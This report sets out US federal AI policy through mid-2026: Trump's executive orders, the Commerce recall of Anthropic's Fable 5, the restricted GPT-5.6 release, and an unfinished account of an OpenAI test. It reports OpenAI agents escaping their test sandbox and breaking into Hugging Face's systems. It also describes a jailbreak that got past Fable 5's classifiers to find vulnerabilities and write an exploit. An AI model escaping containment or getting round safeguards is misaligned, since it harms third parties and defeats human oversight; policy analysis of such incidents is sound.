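# Trump's July 2026 remark on AI controls after the OpenAI agent incident

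## The event in brief, and federal AI policy to March 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at the American company OpenAI, AI agents got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to store and share their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the intrusion. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about AI controls on 29 July, he replied, "We're looking at controls," and added that he did not want restrictions that would put the United States behind China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). On 29 September, he signed an accord with leaders of the main American AI companies that provides for internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*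 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the whole accord as voluntary.

Trump made the July remark eighteen months into his second term. Until then, his AI policy had mostly been to remove federal rules and try to stop states from writing their own. What "controls" could mean in practice depended on the government's existing powers.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are sometimes called "frontier labs", as PBS explains. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent with a command line can break into a computer itself, unlike a chatbot, which can at worst tell someone how. Developers therefore test agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment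 meant to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems. When newspapers call an agent "rogue", they mean that it acted outside what its developer intended or allowed, not necessarily that it was malicious.

Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, which they can withdraw at any time. Others release an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall those copies, so a control that relies on giving orders to the developer is much less effective after the weights are published.

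An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It draws on powers the Constitution or Congress has already given the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Trump's AI orders all end by stating that agencies must carry them out "consistent with applicable law" and that nobody gains a right to enforce them in court.

### Kinds of control

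Governments can control AI in several ways, which differ in when they take effect and in whether a company can say no.

In voluntary testing, a developer lets government staff examine a model, usually before release, but keeps the right to refuse. The federal standards institute, NIST, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. Under a licensing scheme, developers would legally need permission before releasing a model, as drug companies do for new medicines. The United States has no such scheme for AI models, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier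 models authorises one.

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a given item abroad. The US government had used export controls mainly for advanced chips and the machines that make them until June 2026, when the administration applied them to two models made by Anthropic. A shutdown order would let the government slow, suspend or switch off a model. The press calls this a kill switch, a term that also appears in one bill in Congress.

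A compulsory audit requires a developer to let in outside examiners, and its effect depends largely on what they examine. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, describes an Illinois bill under which the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own policies. A US House bill would instead have auditors accredited by the Commerce Department check the security of the models themselves, according to a Reuters report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. The accounting firm EY says a draft House bill of June 2026 includes incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection.

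Liability applies after the fact. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, for instance under 18 U.S.C. 1030, the federal statute against breaking into computers. Victims can bring civil suits for their losses, and the prospect of paying gives a developer a reason to take care beforehand.

Procurement is another tool, since the government can set terms for any company that wants to sell to it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes procurement guidelines, export controls and voluntary testing as the building blocks of the administration's approach. Trump could use all three without a new law, and the government could also bring prosecutions under existing criminal statutes. But the Congressional Research Service treats a general duty to have models tested before release as a choice for Congress.

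### The federal bodies

The Commerce Department comes up more often than any other. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and decides on licences. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works with developers to evaluate their frontier models. CAISI was formerly the AI Safety Institute, as the legal research group LawAI notes.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps organizations such as power grid operators and hospitals defend theirs. It can issue binding directives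 to federal agencies but not to AI companies.

Two White House officials also appear repeatedly. The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy across the agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whose formal title is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, has helped draft most of the AI documents. He shared that work on the 2025 documents with the investor David Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

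None of these bodies licenses AI models for use at home.

### January 2025: the end of Biden's order

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the closest the federal government had come to regulating frontier models. Section 4.2 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training, security and safety test results.

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked orders and memoranda, with the AI order between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening statement of reasons criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

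The reasons followed three days later in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register printed as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden's policies, on this account, were barriers to innovation, and America needed AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In practical terms it did three things:

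- It had senior officials go through everything the agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.
- It gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda from the Biden years.
- It asked for an action plan within 180 days.

The instruction covered only measures that conflicted with the new policy, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes it as ending all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. The AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, continued under its new name. But the compulsory reporting had lost its basis, and Trump did not replace it with any other duty on developers.

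### July 2025: the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, appeared on 23 July 2025 and changed no law. The text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists of short arguments, each followed by "recommended policy actions" for named agencies.

The plan argued against regulation, federal or state, on the grounds that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It asked the budget office to work with agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also asked for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to ensure they did not rest on theories of liability that burden innovation. Agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding. The plan supported open-weight models and left the decision to publish weights to the developer.

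A second strand of the plan got less attention but became more relevant after July 2026. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, listing cyberattacks first. It also acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan therefore recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for such risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and that CISA's playbooks for responding to cyber incidents be rewritten to take account of AI. It called for research into how models work inside and how to control them, which LawAI welcomed. It also called for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but did not mention withholding American models from anyone. These recommendations gave work to agencies and invited developers to cooperate, but did not require developers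 to test models or report accidents.

O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' ditches Biden guardrails, 'red tape'*, report both sides of the argument at the time. Sacks compared trying to stop the technology to ordering back the tides: "If we don't do it, somebody else will." More than 100 groups, including unions, parents' organisations and privacy advocates, signed a resolution against a policy they thought industry had written for itself. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who helped lead them, expected every question about jobs, air, water or children to be met with "But what about China?" Sacks's point is serious if a rival would build the same thing at the same speed, but it is a better argument against stopping development than against asking a developer to report what went wrong in a test.

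### December 2025: the order against state laws

With no federal rules in place, states wrote their own. In 2025, California and New York passed acts that require developers of large advanced models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. The administration had backed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted it down in July 2025.

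Trump's next attempt was Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order argues that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond state borders and interfere with interstate commerce. Its example of a law that encourages bias is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The underlying concern in all three arguments is the race with "adversaries for supremacy".

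A president cannot strike down a state law by executive order, so the order worked indirectly. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill overriding conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

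Two of the order's less noticed clauses directly affect frontier developers. The Commerce list had to include any state law that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, which exposed state reporting requirements to challenge. The order also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This was the order's only provision for a possible binding federal duty on developers, and its purpose was to displace the state requirements.

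It is doubtful that the order achieved much. Six months later, Levy found no indication that the administration had sued a state or withheld any money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The law firm Lathrop GPM advised its clients that state laws would stay enforceable until courts ruled or Congress acted. The order seems to have worked best as a way to persuade Republicans. A Utah bill modelled on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". The speaker of the Florida House held back AI legislation, saying Trump wanted the matter left to Washington. Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, replied that Washington was not doing anything.

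### March 2026: the legislative framework

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the recommendations that the December order had asked for as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework recommends that Congress pass particular laws, whereas the Action Plan set out a strategy. The framework is not binding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) stress in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

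Most of its few pages concern children's safety, electricity bills, copyright, free speech and job training. Its only recommendation on frontier models, under the heading of strengthening communities, is that Congress should make sure that the national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, and that they plan for the risks, in part by consulting the developers. The document also recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to write AI rules, and that it rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

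The firmest language concerns the states. They should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They also should not penalise a developer when a third party uses its model to break the law. That clause does not mention harm done by a developer's own agents during a test. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children.

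There is a reasonable case for the federal claim. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, and the subject has an obvious military side. The problem is that, on a plain reading, the framework would have overridden the California and New York requirements for catastrophe protocols without proposing a similar federal one.

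Congress did not take it up quickly. A bipartisan draft appeared in the House in June, and Levy reported "withering criticism" of it from key members of both parties. By then, as Axios put it, Capitol Hill was "frozen on AI" with the midterm elections approaching, and the administration was making policy by executive action.

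## May and June 2026: one voluntary order and one compulsory one

The administration began to reconsider its approach after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Over the next three months, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their models before release, and his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models that customers were already using.

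### Mythos and the calls for vetting

Most software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to crash a machine or take it over. Finding the serious ones and writing code to exploit them used to require expertise that few people had. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

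Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This was meant to let defenders fix their systems before anyone else had a similar model. Anthropic had reason to exaggerate the model's abilities, but the British government's testers broadly agreed with its assessment. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier frontier models, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first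 AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

The White House's first response was informal. The administration reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview on national security grounds, which the law firm Jones Walker dates to 30 April. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. He adds that OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, without the same scrutiny.

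Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) says the administration was considering a general system for vetting AI models in early May. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest, describing a process in which models would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Daniel Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it was a mistake even to consider compulsory vetting. He argued that it would do little for security and a good deal of harm to innovation and competition in an industry that was contributing more than its share of American growth.

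On 18 May, more than 60 of Trump's own supporters sent him a letter asking for compulsory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. The signers included Steve Bannon, an adviser in Trump's first term, and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. The letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public, compares AI with nuclear systems and aviation and attacks the "unelected elites" who run AI companies. Axios found that the prevailing view in the White House was the opposite of the letter's, and that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

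The signers had some claim to speak for Republican voters. In a poll published on 22 May by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. An advocacy group's poll calls for some caution, especially when the question mentions a threat to national security. But Kahn notes that other polls had also found that most Republicans feared AI's effects on jobs and children.

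### The signing cancelled on 21 May

By then, officials had drafted an order much milder than what Hassett or Bannon wanted. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before wider release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. The hard bargaining had been within the government, where the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos.

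Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives around him in the Oval Office. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken with Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk since Wednesday night. PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the order to be shelved. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites reports of a less flattering reason, that the leading chief executives could not come and would have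 sent deputies.

Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still attended briefings on the draft, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. The draft had a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement, but this only partly addresses his objection, because a later president could revoke the whole order, including that clause. By then the agencies would have the staff, the tests and the habit of reviewing models.

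One of Axios' industry sources did not see what expertise the Treasury had in finding software flaws, a job that usually falls to CISA and NIST. The source also wondered whether a company that had given a model to the US government for 90 days could share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who supported the draft, acknowledged these drawbacks. Developers that took part would release their models later than those that didn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to handle every model that might arrive in a 90-day window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed to a recent three-month period with six releases. Giving officials a say in choosing early users would also let them favor some companies over others. The two scholars still thought the draft was worth these drawbacks because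 the government was already getting involved case by case, through back channels. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would have to improvise its response to the next serious threat under pressure. They published this on 26 May, and Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic seventeen days later.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling it. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* explains that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. A smaller edit added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, where the draft had named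 only the director of NIST.

Section 3 of the order, in the White House's text, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a threshold for "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. CAISI, which had been testing models for the government until then, is involved only through NIST, which the three lead agencies must consult.

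The test measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that tended to ignore its instructions, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but because the threshold is secret, an engineer without a security clearance cannot look it up and work out in advance whether a model will cross it.

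The same section orders a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use it to strengthen their defences.

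Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period runs before a model's release to the trusted partners. Many reports described it instead as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, or fix when the public gets it. On this reading, a company and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. That would be an ambitious use of a vague text, but nothing in the text prevents it. The schedule also depends on a planned release, so it does not cover a developer's in-house tests of a model it has no immediate plan to share.

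Section 3(c) then provides that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause restricts the government less than it seems to. Just Security's essay argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order cites none. The clause also applies only to "this section", and a later provision preserves the powers Congress has already given to agencies, including export control.

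Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. CISA had 30 days to issue directives for protecting civilian federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Section 2(d) also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. This coordination is needed because maintainers could face thousands of overlapping reports if several companies use Mythos-like models to scan the same programs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, so it is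 unclear who will pay for it.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. It creates no new offence, which would need an act of Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders said a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order was not really voluntary and expected officials to use its open-ended text to control other aspects of AI, including content. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would leave gaps if a major developer declined to join, if the threshold covered too few models, or if 30 days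 proved too short to find the risks. It added that a government store of model details and vulnerability data would attract attackers. Sanders and Thierer disagree about the order's strength, but the text partly supports each of them, because it lets a developer refuse everything and sets few limits on what officials may ask for.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 to 30 June

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few of its Glasswing partners for defensive work.

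The most important safeguards on Fable 5 were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A technique for getting around such safeguards is called a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

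At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a named export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter required the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it complied by switching off both models for everyone within hours.

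The government's action in June was a recall, since Fable 5 had already been on the market for three days and Anthropic spoke of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A recall is more disruptive than a delay because customers have already built the product into their work. Several later reports suggest instead that the government stopped these models before release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) counts the episode as a case of a developer's best model being held back from general release, and *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) describes Anthropic as negotiating over safeguards "before releasing its latest model". The confusion may come from the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did choose to hold back.

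The two sides disagreed about almost everything that led up to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by Sacks. He said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the government then issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. Three weeks earlier, Sacks had opposed a voluntary review because it might turn into licensing.

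Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model, because no developer can make one that resists every jailbreak.

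The later evidence mostly favours Anthropic on the severity of the jailbreak, although much of it comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Press accounts of the government's concern had been more alarming. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises them as describing access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Commerce did not publish evidence for that version. Officials acting on a Friday afternoon may well have known less than they did two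 weeks later. That is a reason to act quickly in a real emergency, but also to be careful about what counts as an emergency.

Political tensions with Anthropic raised doubts about the government's motives for the June order. In February, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow all lawful uses of its technology unless autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance were excluded. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives by publicly explaining the threat, the remedy and how likely other models were to face the same treatment.

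Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* also records the 30 June date.

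By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests during routine coding. On the day it got its product back, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, computing power for government testing, and participation in the new clearinghouse. Anthropic says these promises build on nearly two years of cooperation. They also closely match what the government had asked developers to offer voluntarily in the June order.

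### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The licence requirement also applies when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

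Commerce can use an is-informed letter to impose such a requirement on one company immediately and privately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. The department had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

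The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relies on two provisions. The first, in the 2018 act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second provision an odd basis for an order against all foreigners, particularly as the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual grounds for worrying about foreign spies, but they found no precedent for turning that worry into a requirement that applied regardless of country or use.

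The harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone uses Fable 5, their request goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model itself stays on the servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Commerce had also given up the obvious means of imposing one in May 2025, when it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that had put certain model weights on the control list.

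Another possibility is that the model's answers count as technology when they contain information necessary to build or use a controlled hacking tool. The user does receive those answers, and Rozenshtein finds this theory arguable. But the published letter required a licence for the two models themselves. It did not mention answers or identify the controlled items they would help someone make. Controlling dangerous answers also would not justify banning harmless ones unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

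The remaining theory, access, is the broadest and has the weakest support in existing law. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still on its website, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The pending bill is only modest evidence of what the law already means, and weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt.

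Commerce has a serious reply based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way. If access lets someone extract the technology, giving access may be a way of releasing it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation may well be a bigger danger than reverse engineering ever was, but that is a reason to change the rule. Concern about distillation also fits poorly with an order that shut out a single user in Canada as completely as a Chinese laboratory.

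Other statutes would not have helped much. The president's emergency economic powers are broader than export law in some respects, and the Treasury already uses them to bar some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has forbidden their use against "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably count as such materials. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular route, in which Commerce would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

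Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, a day before the letter became public. Based on the published text, the parts about sharing weights with foreign employees still look defensible, but the general ban on foreign users looks weak. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. It had employees in Canada who used Fable 5, and it argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

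Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that same month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds it unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the letter, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thought Congress would have to create a process if the government meant to switch frontier models on and off.

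### GPT-5.6 and how voluntary the system was

OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser then asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman also spoke on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios' source.

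OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. It would share customers' names with the government, which would give feedback. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and does not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" while it worked with officials on the framework that Trump had ordered.

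The security case for the delay was reasonable but not overwhelming. Sol, the strongest version, was OpenAI's best model yet for cybersecurity, and Axios' source described its abilities as "Mythos-like". In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical" under its own risk policy, but conceded that such thresholds cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

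CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, the company announced a public launch for Thursday 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it the green light. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decided on releases and that all the testing was voluntary. A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

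The official had a good case on the law. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI itself described its cooperation as voluntary. Axios' source also said that the company had been working with the administration since before Anthropic switched off its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. Cooperating could also benefit OpenAI, because a company that helps design the rules can shape them in its favour. The Just Security essay on the June order predicts that the largest developers will gain at the expense of smaller ones because they have the best access to officials.

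Still, a request was harder to refuse after 12 June. OpenAI knew that Commerce could take a competing product off the market in an evening, on a legal theory that would take months to challenge. Refusing would have been a considerable risk to take just to launch two weeks earlier. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the result as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", built from laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote of an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics of the system told Roytburg and Nolan that officials could favour one company over another because there were no published criteria, and that the company that lost out could not appeal.

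The direct disruption was limited. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began. Many people would accept a delay of that length for models that might help criminals attack banks or power grids, and a licensing system with formal hearings could easily take longer. But companies could not predict how the government would treat the next model. It had paid little attention to GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, but it issued an export order for Fable 5 after launch and made a request about GPT-5.6 before launch. The framework due on 1 August was supposed to replace these case-by-case decisions with a repeatable process.

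## July 2026: what OpenAI's agents did

On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 went on general sale, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their sandbox and reached the internet. A few of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, whereas the disputes in June had been about when a model could be released to the public.

### The test and the early signs

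The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write code that exploits it. It proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Developers run such tests to learn what a model could do if misused, so OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages.

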